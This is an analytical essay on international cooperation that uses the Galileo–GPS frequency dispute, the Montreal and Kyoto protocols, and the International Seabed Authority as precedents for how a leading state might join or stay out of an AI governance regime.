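
### The dispute over overlapping signals

Galileo was to have an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for governments. The Europeans considered putting the encrypted signal on the frequencies the United States had chosen for M-code, its new military GPS signal.

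Lewis reports that the Americans feared the overlap would accidentally degrade GPS. The trade newspaper SpaceNews reports that both systems would have worked normally and that the overlap broke no international rule. The more serious problem was jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out a signal with noise on the same frequency. If an enemy were using Galileo's encrypted signal, the Americans could not jam it without also jamming the signal that guided their own weapons.

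On 1 December 2001, the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to several European defence ministers about the overlap between Galileo and GPS. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes him as saying that it would make it harder to protect GPS in a crisis while denying similar services to an enemy. He asked the ministers to pass on his concerns before their transport colleagues met on 7 December to discuss Galileo. The transport ministers failed to agree, and a summit a week later put off the decision until March.

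The EU's transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, complained publicly of American pressure. In its reply, *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (Times Higher Education, 2002), her department suggested that the letter's main purpose was to protect an American monopoly on secure navigation. The department accepted that nobody could jam one of two overlapping signals without jamming the other, but said Europe had already proposed ways around the problem. The ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002. Lewis thinks the letter may have backfired, partly because European defence ministries had less influence over civilian projects than the Pentagon did.

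Some Americans suspected that the overlap was deliberate. According to SpaceNews, the French government had pressed for the overlap, which would have made Galileo very hard for the United States to jam. The rest of Europe had less reason to want this, since most of the countries involved belonged to NATO and planned to use M-code themselves.

### The 2004 agreement

The United States first argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary, and then that Galileo should be a subordinate part of GPS. By 2003, Lewis writes, it had recognised that it couldn't stop a determined Europe. It then tried to make the systems compatible, and the two sides signed an agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004.

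The deal centred on a trade over frequencies. Europe moved its encrypted signal away from M-code, and in return the United States agreed that its future satellites would carry the same type of civilian signal as Galileo's open service. According to the technical annex to the *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2011), all three signals share a central frequency of 1,575.42 MHz, but each has most of its power in two bands, one on either side of it.

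| Signal | Intended users | Approximate distance of the bands from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Common civilian signal | Anyone | 1 MHz |
| M-code | US and allied forces | 10 MHz |
| Galileo's encrypted signal | European governments | 15 MHz |

The edges of the two encrypted signals still overlap, but M-code has almost no power at the frequencies where Galileo's signal is strongest. The United States could therefore jam both Galileo signals and keep using M-code. Europe had in effect accepted that American forces could block Galileo in a war zone.

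The common civilian signal makes it easier for one cheap chip to use both systems. A receiver normally needs four satellites to work out its position and the time. If tall buildings hide most of the sky, it might see only two GPS satellites and two Galileo ones. It could combine them, but the systems keep slightly different time, and that difference would be a fifth unknown. The two sides therefore agreed to broadcast the difference. They also agreed to match their map coordinates as closely as possible to an international standard. American and European users would each benefit from satellites that the other side had paid for.

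Both sides promised to publish the information manufacturers need to build receivers for the open signals. They also agreed to consult each other before requiring anyone to use a particular system, which addressed an American fear that Europe would make airlines pay for Galileo. If either side wanted to change its signals, the other had three months to object, but only on grounds of national security or radio interference.

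In the backbone model, the owner of the larger network gains by refusing to connect once its lead is large enough. Yet the United States agreed to connect GPS with Galileo when GPS had a full constellation and Galileo had no satellites. It had an extra reason to agree, because Europe was going to build Galileo anyway and could have designed it in a way that weakened American weapons. Europe's ability to do this probably mattered more in the negotiations than any appeal to the common interest.

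The agreement gave Europe no control over GPS and the United States no control over Galileo. Each side paid for and ran its own satellites. They set up working groups, but no body in which one could outvote the other, and agreed to settle disputes by consultation. Either could leave with a year's notice. Europe had protected itself by buying a second system, which was expensive. The plan for private companies to share the cost later collapsed, and SpaceNews reports that the EU had to use money meant for farm subsidies to rescue the project.

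### China's place in Galileo

On 30 October 2003, China agreed to join Galileo and pledged €200 million. In October 2004, its official agency joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed development. According to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*, €70 million of the pledge was for the development phase. China would spend almost all of the €200 million at home, on ground equipment and its own navigation industry. It deposited only €5 million for a small ownership stake.

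The American government disliked the arrangement. Lewis thought China would gain little technology directly but would learn a good deal about navigation satellites, as it had from other foreign partnerships.

By mid-2006, China's stake was about to lapse because the Joint Undertaking would close at the end of the year. A new authority, with no place for governments outside Europe, would own Galileo. China had also sought access to the encrypted signal, but no government outside Europe could use it. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* quotes the European representative of a Chinese state space company as saying "we were invited, and then we were uninvited." It blames China's loss of influence on security concerns and the failure of the original financing plan.

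Europe, which had started Galileo because the United States would not share control of GPS, now refused to share control of Galileo. China already had a regional system, BeiDou, with three satellites. In 2006 it told European governments that it would expand BeiDou into a global system, then called Compass, with 24 satellites in medium Earth orbit. It planned to put its military signal on the frequencies of Galileo's encrypted service, and perhaps on M-code frequencies too.

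This gave the Europeans the same problem they had earlier created for the Americans. In one example from SpaceNews, officials responding to a threat to a dam could not jam the Chinese signal without cutting off their own emergency teams. But Europe had less to offer China than the Americans had offered Europe. The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) reports that talks had stalled after two recent rounds, and that China said it could not wait for an agreement before testing its system. Shen, a Chinese professor, said Europe would have to offer enough compensation to make China move. BeiDou began full global service in 2020.

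### Whether the rivals would have come anyway

Selective Availability, the deliberate blurring of civilian GPS signals, can't alone explain Galileo, because Europe approved the development phase almost two years after the blurring ended. The American refusal to share control is a more plausible cause. The European Commission had called a joint system probably the cheapest option, and it turned to an independent one after that refusal.

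Lewis nonetheless doubts that a more generous American offer would have been enough. Europe strongly wanted independence in space, and President Chirac of France warned that without Galileo the continent would become an American "vassal". In *GPS versus Galileo*, a US Air Force officer's thesis, Beidleman (2006) finds that Europe pursued Galileo for better performance, independence and commercial gain. Shared control of GPS might have satisfied some of these aims, but the United States never offered it, so nobody can say how Europe would have responded.

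Japan depended on the same American system as Europe, with the same deliberate errors, yet it issued a joint statement with the United States recognising GPS as a global standard. A leading state's refusal to share control therefore doesn't always produce a rival system, because the follower also needs the money and political will to build one.

The argument that the rival system would have been built anyway is stronger for China. It launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000, three years before it joined Galileo. A European official told SpaceNews that the Chinese saw Galileo as a commercial matter and Compass as a strategic one. A country that might one day fight the United States would be unlikely to let its armed forces depend on GPS, or on a European system that American forces could jam.

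Exclusion may still have affected when China built a global system and which frequencies it chose. Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer cited in Inside GNSS, suspected that the overlap was a calculated response to the way Europe had treated China. Like France, China also had a straightforward military reason to want a signal that others couldn't safely jam. There is better support for Weeden's other claim, that strict American export controls did not stop China from putting a working navigation system into orbit.

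Withholding control probably made Galileo more likely and may have sped up BeiDou, though it seems unlikely to have been its main cause. It also affected how compatible the systems were. Europe and the United States had things to trade and reached an agreement, but China, once shut out of Galileo, had little reason to make its signals convenient for Europe.

### Why a signal is easier to share than a model

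A company can build a GPS receiver from published specifications without learning how to make an atomic clock or launch a satellite. Outsiders can also check the signal without permission. When Selective Availability ended, tracking stations in Antarctica, Russia, China and elsewhere recorded the change, which took a minute or two.

No outsider can check an unreleased AI model in this way. States could publish common test methods and formats for incident reports, much as they publish signal specifications, but testers would still need access to the model, and that access may expose secrets.

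A small part of the 2004 agreement did involve this kind of secret. The criteria for deciding whether one side's signals endangered the other's military use were classified, and only European countries with a security agreement with the United States could see them in full. Commission staff needed a security clearance from one of those countries to see or discuss one of the three documents. The United States could share these secrets because most of the countries receiving them were its military allies, and it had no such alliance with China.

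Rival navigation systems can also benefit each other's users, because a receiver works better with more satellites in view. But a second frontier AI model doesn't make the first one safer, and it also needs testing.

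## The ozone layer: the Montreal Protocol, with Kyoto as the contrast

In September 1987 the United States, 23 other countries and the European Economic Community signed a treaty in Montreal to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, but they also damaged the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, and in the mid-1970s the United States had accounted for nearly half of global CFC use. Yet the US government pushed harder for the treaty than almost any other government. Ten years later it helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases but never ratified it. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that the United States was mostly following its own interests both times.

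### Rules at home came first

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise through the atmosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. Researchers had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer, and American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most sprays. Most European governments refused to do the same. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports, and the chemical company ICI strongly influenced British policy.

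When the United States began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to adopt the ban on CFC sprays that it already had. Those countries would bear nearly all of the new costs, and Americans would share the benefits. In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The United States later proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, while the Europeans wanted only a freeze. They agreed to cut CFCs by 50% from 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze halons, related chemicals used to fight fires.

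DuPont had also changed its position. In the 1970s one of its senior executives told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was pure speculation. In 1986 the company supported an international freeze, apparently because it had made progress on substitutes. It wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production wouldn't move to those that stayed out. Sunstein thinks it also cared about its public image and expected to beat foreign producers in the market for substitutes. The American rules had given the country's industry a reason to look for substitutes and left it less to lose from a treaty.

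### A hundred to one

In the spring of 1987, President Reagan's officials were still arguing about how strictly to limit ozone-depleting chemicals. That May, Thomas Moore of the president's Council of Economic Advisers sent them *Ozone Background Paper* (1987), which estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would save about 993,000 American lives, worth $1,328 billion, and would cost at most $13 billion. The benefits would be about 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would add $106 billion in benefits. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for senior officials, described the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous".

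EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the source of the better-known figures, put the treaty's benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion and its costs at $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would pay the same $21 billion and gain $1,373 billion. The agency finished this analysis in August 1988, months after the United States had ratified the treaty, so these figures can't explain the decision, though Moore's could.

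EPA counted benefits to Americans born before 2075 and costs up to that year. Avoided skin cancer deaths made up 96% of the benefits, and the rest came from things like non-fatal cancers, cataracts, crops and fish. It valued each avoided death at $3 million, an amount that rose with incomes, and discounted future benefits and costs by 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $138 today. At 6% it counts as about $3. Since most of the deaths were far in the future, the choice of rate made an enormous difference:

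| Discount rate | Value of an avoided death | Benefit of avoided deaths minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3 million | $43,154 billion |
| 1% | $3 million | $10,873 billion |
| 2% | $3 million | $3,419 billion |
| 6% | $3 million | $49 billion |
| 2% | $2 million | $2,272 billion |
| 2% | $12 million | $13,740 billion |

Even at a 6% discount rate, the avoided deaths were worth $54 billion, while the controls cost $5 billion. Also cutting the value of each avoided death to $2 million would reduce the benefit to $36 billion, still about seven times the cost. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) says that officials recognised these as ethical choices, and that once they decided to treat generations equally, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. The table suggests that they would have reached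 the same answer even if they had discounted the future quite heavily.

The science was less certain than the table suggests. *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, published by CEI, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, accuses the agency of grossly overstating the benefits of its ozone rules and objects that nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. Sunstein also reproduces a rough global estimate, based on a Canadian study, of 333,500 skin cancer deaths avoided by 2060. EPA expected the treaty to prevent 3.65 million such deaths in the United States alone, though over a much longer period. Even so, the figures based on the Canadian study put global benefits at more than four times global costs.

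If the United States had acted alone, it would mainly have delayed the loss of ozone. Sunstein reports an expected loss of 15.7% by 2050 without controls, 10.4% if only the United States made cuts, and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, the expected loss was 50% without controls and 49% with American cuts alone. Other countries' participation was therefore worth about $2,200 billion to the United States and cost it nothing extra. In the joining model, the United States was a leader with no prize to give up.

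### Why large treaties usually achieve little

Other countries had less to gain, and some might have preferred to let the Americans and Europeans do the work. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked which treaties can survive when no outside authority enforces them. Such treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider by joining. In his models, when many countries share a resource, these treaties barely improve on what the countries would do separately.

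A simplified version shows why. Each of ten states can pay 3 units for a programme that gives every state 2, as in the table in the opening section. Suppose that treaty members do whatever is best for the members as a group. Two members will both run programmes, because each then gets 4 and pays 3. If either leaves, the other stops and both end up with 0, so both stay. With three members, each would get 6 − 3 = 3, but any one of them could leave and get 4 without paying, because the other two would carry on. The treaty therefore stays at two members and produces 34 units of net benefit for the ten states, compared with 170 under full cooperation.

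Now suppose each programme gives every state only 0.4 units. Seven members wouldn't run their programmes, because each would get 2.8 units and give up 3. Eight would, because each would get 3.2, and if any of them left, the other seven would stop too. This treaty has far more members, but even full cooperation among all ten states would be worth only 10 units, and the treaty achieves 8. Large memberships tend to form where there is little to gain from cooperating.

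A treaty can escape this by making it less attractive to stay out. In the first example, as in the opening section's table, a penalty worth more than 1 unit is enough to keep a state in. Suppose the penalty is a trade restriction, and each member that applies it reduces an outsider's payoff by 0.2 units. Five members would only cancel the gain from staying out, so the penalty needs at least six members to make joining the better choice. The Montreal Protocol helped ensure it had enough members by taking effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Even the first outsiders to face the penalty would therefore lose access to most of the market.

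### Trade limits and a fund with two majorities

Article 4 of the treaty required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained them. It also restricted exports to non-members. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was meeting the treaty's limits. A producer that stayed out would lose most of its foreign customers, and a country with no CFC industry would lose most of its suppliers. These rules covered trade with countries outside the treaty, though Sunstein describes them as sanctions on countries that don't comply.

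The threat was believable because carrying it out would cost members little. CFCs were a small part of world trade, and substitutes were being developed. Shutting out foreign CFCs also protected companies that had paid to switch.

Trade limits did little to address the complaints of developing countries, which used few CFCs but wanted refrigerators. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of CFCs. Skin cancer from ozone loss also mainly threatens people with light skin, so many poor countries would have been paying to protect others. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to cut it. In 1990 members also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India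 in 1992.

Seven developing countries and seven others sit on the Fund's executive committee, each with one vote regardless of what it pays. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of all the votes cast and a majority within each group. When all 14 vote, four members of either group can block a decision, but no single state can. The United States has one of the 14 votes, whereas it started with 61% of the votes in Intelsat.

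This was a cheap concession, at least by the American government's own estimates. EPA calculated that if no more developing countries joined, about 60,000 more Americans born before 2075 would die of skin cancer. By the agency's values, preventing those deaths was worth around $60 billion. Sunstein puts the Fund's initial resources at $400 million, so the United States would have gained far more than it spent even if it had paid the full amount. The committee also decides only how to spend money abroad. It can't inspect American factories, and Washington might have been less willing to share that kind of power.

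Some economists point out that many countries cut their CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required, which might mean they would have done so anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* estimates that without the treaty, CFC production would have tripled over fifty years. Both could be true, because rich countries were cutting while demand in poorer ones grew. In that study, a country's CFC production starts to fall only when income per person reaches about $16,000 in 1986 dollars, so the treaty probably changed the behaviour of poorer countries most.

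### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries but none for China, India or other developing countries. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any agreement that exempted them or seriously harmed the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the treaty in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

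Sunstein takes his figures for Kyoto's costs and benefits to the United States from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table shows them next to EPA's figures for Montreal.

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal, with the treaty** | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| **Montreal, US acts alone** | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| **Kyoto, with the treaty** | 12 | 325 | −313 |
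| **Kyoto, US acts alone** | 0 | 325 | −325 |

*Billions of dollars, in 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.*

Kyoto's benefits were small because it would have reduced warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100. The costs ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Even the lowest cost was more than seven times the benefit. The United States would have received about an eighth of the world's benefits, while Russia and Eastern Europe would have made about $112 billion from selling permits.

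The Senate voted in 1997, before Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000. The estimates available to politicians in the late 1990s varied widely. An early study by the Clinton administration put the increase in an average family's energy bill at $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the total cost per household at $2,700. Economists also disagreed about the protocol's net effect on the world as a whole. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, Barrett (1998) found that the total benefits should exceed the costs if countries made their cuts in the cheapest way. The United States could still have a large net loss, since most of the benefits would go to other countries.

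Kyoto also had no trade penalties. By 2003 Canada's emissions were 24% above their 1990 level, against a target of 6% below, and in 2011 it withdrew without paying anything. The 15 countries then in the European Union eventually met their joint target, though only three were on course in 2003. The later Paris Agreement was also easy to leave. The latest American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

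On these figures, a trade penalty would have had to cost the United States more than $313 billion to make Kyoto worth joining. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may not be credible or legitimate. Nearly everything countries trade takes energy to make, so the countries imposing the penalty would also hurt themselves badly. He recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

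The Montreal Protocol now includes one such agreement. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs, and the US Senate approved the change in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) estimates that the phase-down will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. IGSD campaigns for such measures, so its estimate may be too high, but even a fifth of it would be about three times what Nordhaus and Boyer expected from Kyoto.

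### Self-interest, science or industry

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in Montreal, subtitled his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), "Science Serving Public Policy". Science mattered, because Moore's memo depended on research linking CFCs to ozone loss and ozone loss to cancer. But the British government had access to the same research and still opposed controls for years. In a book that Sunstein quotes, Benedick called the Council of Economic Advisers' study a "major break" in the argument within the administration.

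European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so they could sell them. Commercial motives probably explain why DuPont didn't fight the treaty, but they don't fully explain the American position, since industry was asking for a freeze when the government proposed 95% cuts. They are a better explanation for Britain, where ICI came to see substitutes as a business opportunity. By 1990 the European Community wanted to eliminate CFCs.

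Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, criticises Sunstein for playing down the differences between the two problems and for trusting cost-benefit analysis too much. Sunstein himself raises another difficulty, which is that a government that cared about everyone equally would have made the same two choices, because on the estimates he uses, Montreal was good for both the United States and the world, and Kyoto was bad for both. He replies that American officials were mainly discussing American costs and benefits, and the 1987 memo supports him, since it includes only American deaths. Self-interest seems to me the best of the three explanations, but we can't tell from two treaties how much a leading state would give up for others.

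### What would have to be true of AI

Barrett (1999) describes ozone protection, in its basic form, as resembling a prisoner's dilemma, but the United States didn't face one because it benefited on balance from its own cuts whatever other countries did. AI safety could be similar if most of the harm from American models falls on Americans. Washington would then have reason to regulate its own companies first. Once regulated, those companies would have the reason DuPont had to want the same rules for foreign competitors.

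That depends on officials agreeing about the harm. The EPA could estimate how many cancers a given percentage of ozone loss would cause, and it found controls justified under very different assumptions. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI, where any calculation would depend mostly on the chance of a catastrophe.

A cheap substitute is even harder to find. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which chemical provided it, but some of the capabilities that customers want from a frontier model are the same ones that make it dangerous. An institution limited to testing and incident reporting would be closer to the Montreal case than one that caps how powerful models can be, because those tasks would burden developers far less than giving up capabilities.

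CFCs were also easy to count. The treaty measures a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 30 and exports 50 has used 80. Advanced chips can be counted in a similar way, as Belfield's proposal shows, but AI models cannot.

A ban on chip exports would be a strong penalty, but, like Belfield's chip agreement, it would work best against states behind the leader. An AI treaty might have to force the leading state to join, which the Montreal Protocol never had to do. The countries best placed to try are US allies such as the Netherlands, but their restrictions on chipmaking equipment would also damage their own companies and their relations with Washington.

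## Deep-sea mining: a body the leading state never joined

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. The states that designed it in 1982 wrote terms that the United States rejected. In 1994 they rewrote those terms to bring in the United States and other rich countries, and most of the other rich countries joined. The United States signed the new terms, but the Senate never approved them, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to license deep-sea mining under American law instead.

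Mining companies mostly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Many of these are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

### A seabed that belongs to everyone

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea created the Authority. Most of the Convention covers other matters, such as navigation and fishing, but Part XI declares the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". No state can own any of it, and the Authority must manage mining for everyone's benefit.

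Under the 1982 terms, the Authority would issue mining contracts and also run its own mining company, the Enterprise. Multinational Monitor (1982) described the Enterprise as mining alongside private and state ventures. A company seeking a contract had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or developing countries, so the applicant had no reason to make one part worse.

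The Enterprise would start without money, equipment or expertise. Member states therefore had to help finance its first mine, and contractors had to sell it their technology at a commercial price if it couldn't buy an equivalent elsewhere. The Convention also capped seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, members would hold a conference to review the whole system. If they couldn't agree, three-quarters of them could eventually change it for everyone.

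### Reagan's objections

In 1980, while the talks were still going on, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. It let the US government license American companies to mine in international waters until a treaty was ready.

In January 1982 President Reagan (1982) listed six objectives for the treaty and promised to support ratification if the talks met them. One was to avoid setting undesirable precedents for other international organisations, which suggests his administration was thinking about more than metals. The conference adopted the Convention in April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and in July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. The countries that voted no or abstained were 14% of those in the vote, but Reagan pointed out that they accounted for more than 60% of the world's output and more than 60% of contributions to the United Nations.

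Reagan accepted most of the Convention, including the parts on navigation, and turned it down only because of its rules on deep-seabed mining. No such industry existed yet, and he admitted that demand for the metals did not yet justify one and that nobody knew when it would.

### The terms of 1994

By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the Convention, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The Convention was due to take effect that November, when the Authority would have had very few members able to pay for it or to mine. The UN Secretary-General had started informal talks in 1990 to solve this problem. They led to a new agreement, which the General Assembly adopted by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. The Congressional Research Service (2002) lists the United States among those in favour.

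The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) overrides the 1982 mining rules wherever the two conflict. It at least partly addressed all of Reagan's objections.

| Objection | Change in 1994 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| The rules would deter mining | No production caps and no duty to finance the Enterprise | Companies still had to give up part of the area they proposed |
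| The United States had too small a role | A guaranteed Council seat and voting by groups | It would need allies to block many decisions |
| Amendments could take effect without American approval | No review conference, so changes to the mining system need consensus in the Council | An American delegate could block a change, but the Senate might get no vote |
| Companies had to hand over technology | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or through joint ventures | Governments must help if that fails |
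| National liberation movements could share the benefits | Payments depend on a finance committee that decides by consensus | No outright ban |
| Future miners had no assured access | The Council must accept a recommended application unless large majorities object | Applicants still need a member state to sponsor them |

If the Council's 36 members can't reach consensus, most important decisions need a two-thirds majority. The 1994 agreement also put members into four chambers, and a decision fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers of the metals, big investors in seabed mining, and major exporters from mines on land. The fourth contains the developing countries that hold other seats. A proposal with 33 votes for and three against would pass if the three opponents came from different chambers, but fail if all three came from the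 chamber of large consumers.

Mining applications have even stronger protection. Once the Authority's expert commission recommends one, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in every chamber. Two of the four large consumers could therefore save an application that the other 34 members wanted to reject. If the Council does nothing, the application normally counts as approved after 60 days.

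One seat among the consumers is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect in November 1994. That was the United States, so it could claim the seat even if China's economy became larger. This deals with part of the commitment problem, because the leader's place doesn't depend on keeping its lead.

Supporters of ratification argue that the United States could block most substantive decisions (UNCLOS Debate, *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*). It could block budgets and new mining rules by itself, because these need consensus. To block an ordinary proposal through its chamber, it would need the votes of two of the other three members.

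### Why the Senate still did not consent

President Clinton sent the Convention and the new agreement to the Senate in October 1994. The United States was a provisional member of the Authority while it waited, but that status could last only until November 1998.

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents are enough to stop one. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995 to 2001, refused to take up the Convention. The committee later recommended it twice. The first time, in 2004, *Senate Executive Report 108-10* concluded that the 1994 changes had met the objections of the United States and other industrial countries. The full Senate did not vote either time. In 2012, 34 Republican senators declared they would vote against the Convention.

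The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* argues that Reagan's concerns went well beyond mining. That is hard to reconcile with his promise in January 1982, though the objective of avoiding bad precedents is vague enough to leave room for argument. Other opponents feared that the Authority's power would grow. At a Senate hearing where the law professor Bernard Oxman defended the Convention (*Statement of Bernard H. Oxman*), another witness warned that the Authority's jurisdiction was not limited to the seabed. The 1994 text gives little support for this, since it limits the Authority to the powers that the Convention expressly grants and any others it needs to use them.

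Apart from any objection to the mining rules, opponents had the advantage that the United States lost little by staying out. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1983), Reagan explained his refusal again but announced that the United States would follow the Convention's rules on navigation anyway. American ships already had most of what the treaty offered them, and no American company was about to start mining, so senators could vote no without upsetting many voters.

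The other states had negotiated with the US government, but just over a third of the Senate could block ratification. Anyone designing an AI treaty would face the same difficulty, because concessions that satisfy a president may not persuade enough senators to ratify it.

### Licensing without the Authority

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the 1980 law, issued four exploration licences in 1984. Two holders gave theirs up, and the defence company Lockheed Martin still has the others. AMTI's *Between rocks and a hard place* reports that the company has shown little interest in them. One reason may be that an American licence offers weak protection. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* quotes a 2017 notice in which NOAA warned that a company's rights under US law "are not secured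 internationally".

On 24 April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing in and beyond American waters. Five days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In January 2026, NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), The Metals Company filed a new application the next day and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.

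In September conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying one of the company's exploration applications. Certification does not grant a licence. NOAA must then publish a draft environmental impact statement, take public comments and finalise the statement before it decides (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). The company said it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). An industry blog reports a slower timetable from a NOAA official, who promised the first commercial permit within 12 months (amandavandyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*).

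Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, counted about a dozen applications from at least seven companies since the order. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies have requested or received from the United States total about half as much as the 1.23 million square kilometres under contract with the Authority. Some overlap with the contracted areas, areas reserved for developing countries, or each other.

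NOAA holds that mining the deep seabed is one of the freedoms of the high seas, provided the miner shows reasonable regard for other states. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that no state, even one that has not ratified the Convention, may mine there outside it, according to eNCA's *UN body warns over Trump's deep-sea mining order*.

Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, treats who may mine and who must prevent pollution as separate questions. He argues that even a state outside the Convention must assess environmental harm beforehand and take care to prevent it, because these duties are part of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Mining stirs up clouds of sediment that can drift out of the licensed area, so the United States could not confine the effects to its own licensees' sites.

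### What the Authority and its members did

In July 2026 the Authority's members unanimously supported its exclusive right to regulate mining in the area, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. China's foreign ministry had already said that no country should bypass the Authority, China Daily reported. But the members did not penalize the United States. They discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a section of the international court for the law of the sea, for an advisory opinion. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) condemned the members for not taking a firmer stance.

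The Authority has more power over companies than over the United States. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts with the Authority for some of the seabed that the company wants to mine under American law. The Authority's expert commission opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and the two subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July 2026 the chamber ordered the Authority to give them the information they had requested and treat them fairly, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains. The order didn't settle whether the subsidiaries had broken their contracts. The Council also extended one of their contracts that month.

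The Authority's delays have weakened its position. It has issued exploration contracts since 2001 but still has no finished rules for commercial mining. Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement to demand them within two years, and the Authority missed that deadline in 2023. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports another delay in July 2026. Some of the delay is deliberate, since 46 countries want a moratorium until scientists know more about the damage. The consensus requirement that would have protected the United States also lets other members delay the mining rules.

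### What the concessions bought

The 1994 concessions failed if judged only by American membership. Developing countries gave up compulsory technology transfer, much of their voting power and the guarantee of money for the Enterprise, and the United States now challenges what is left.

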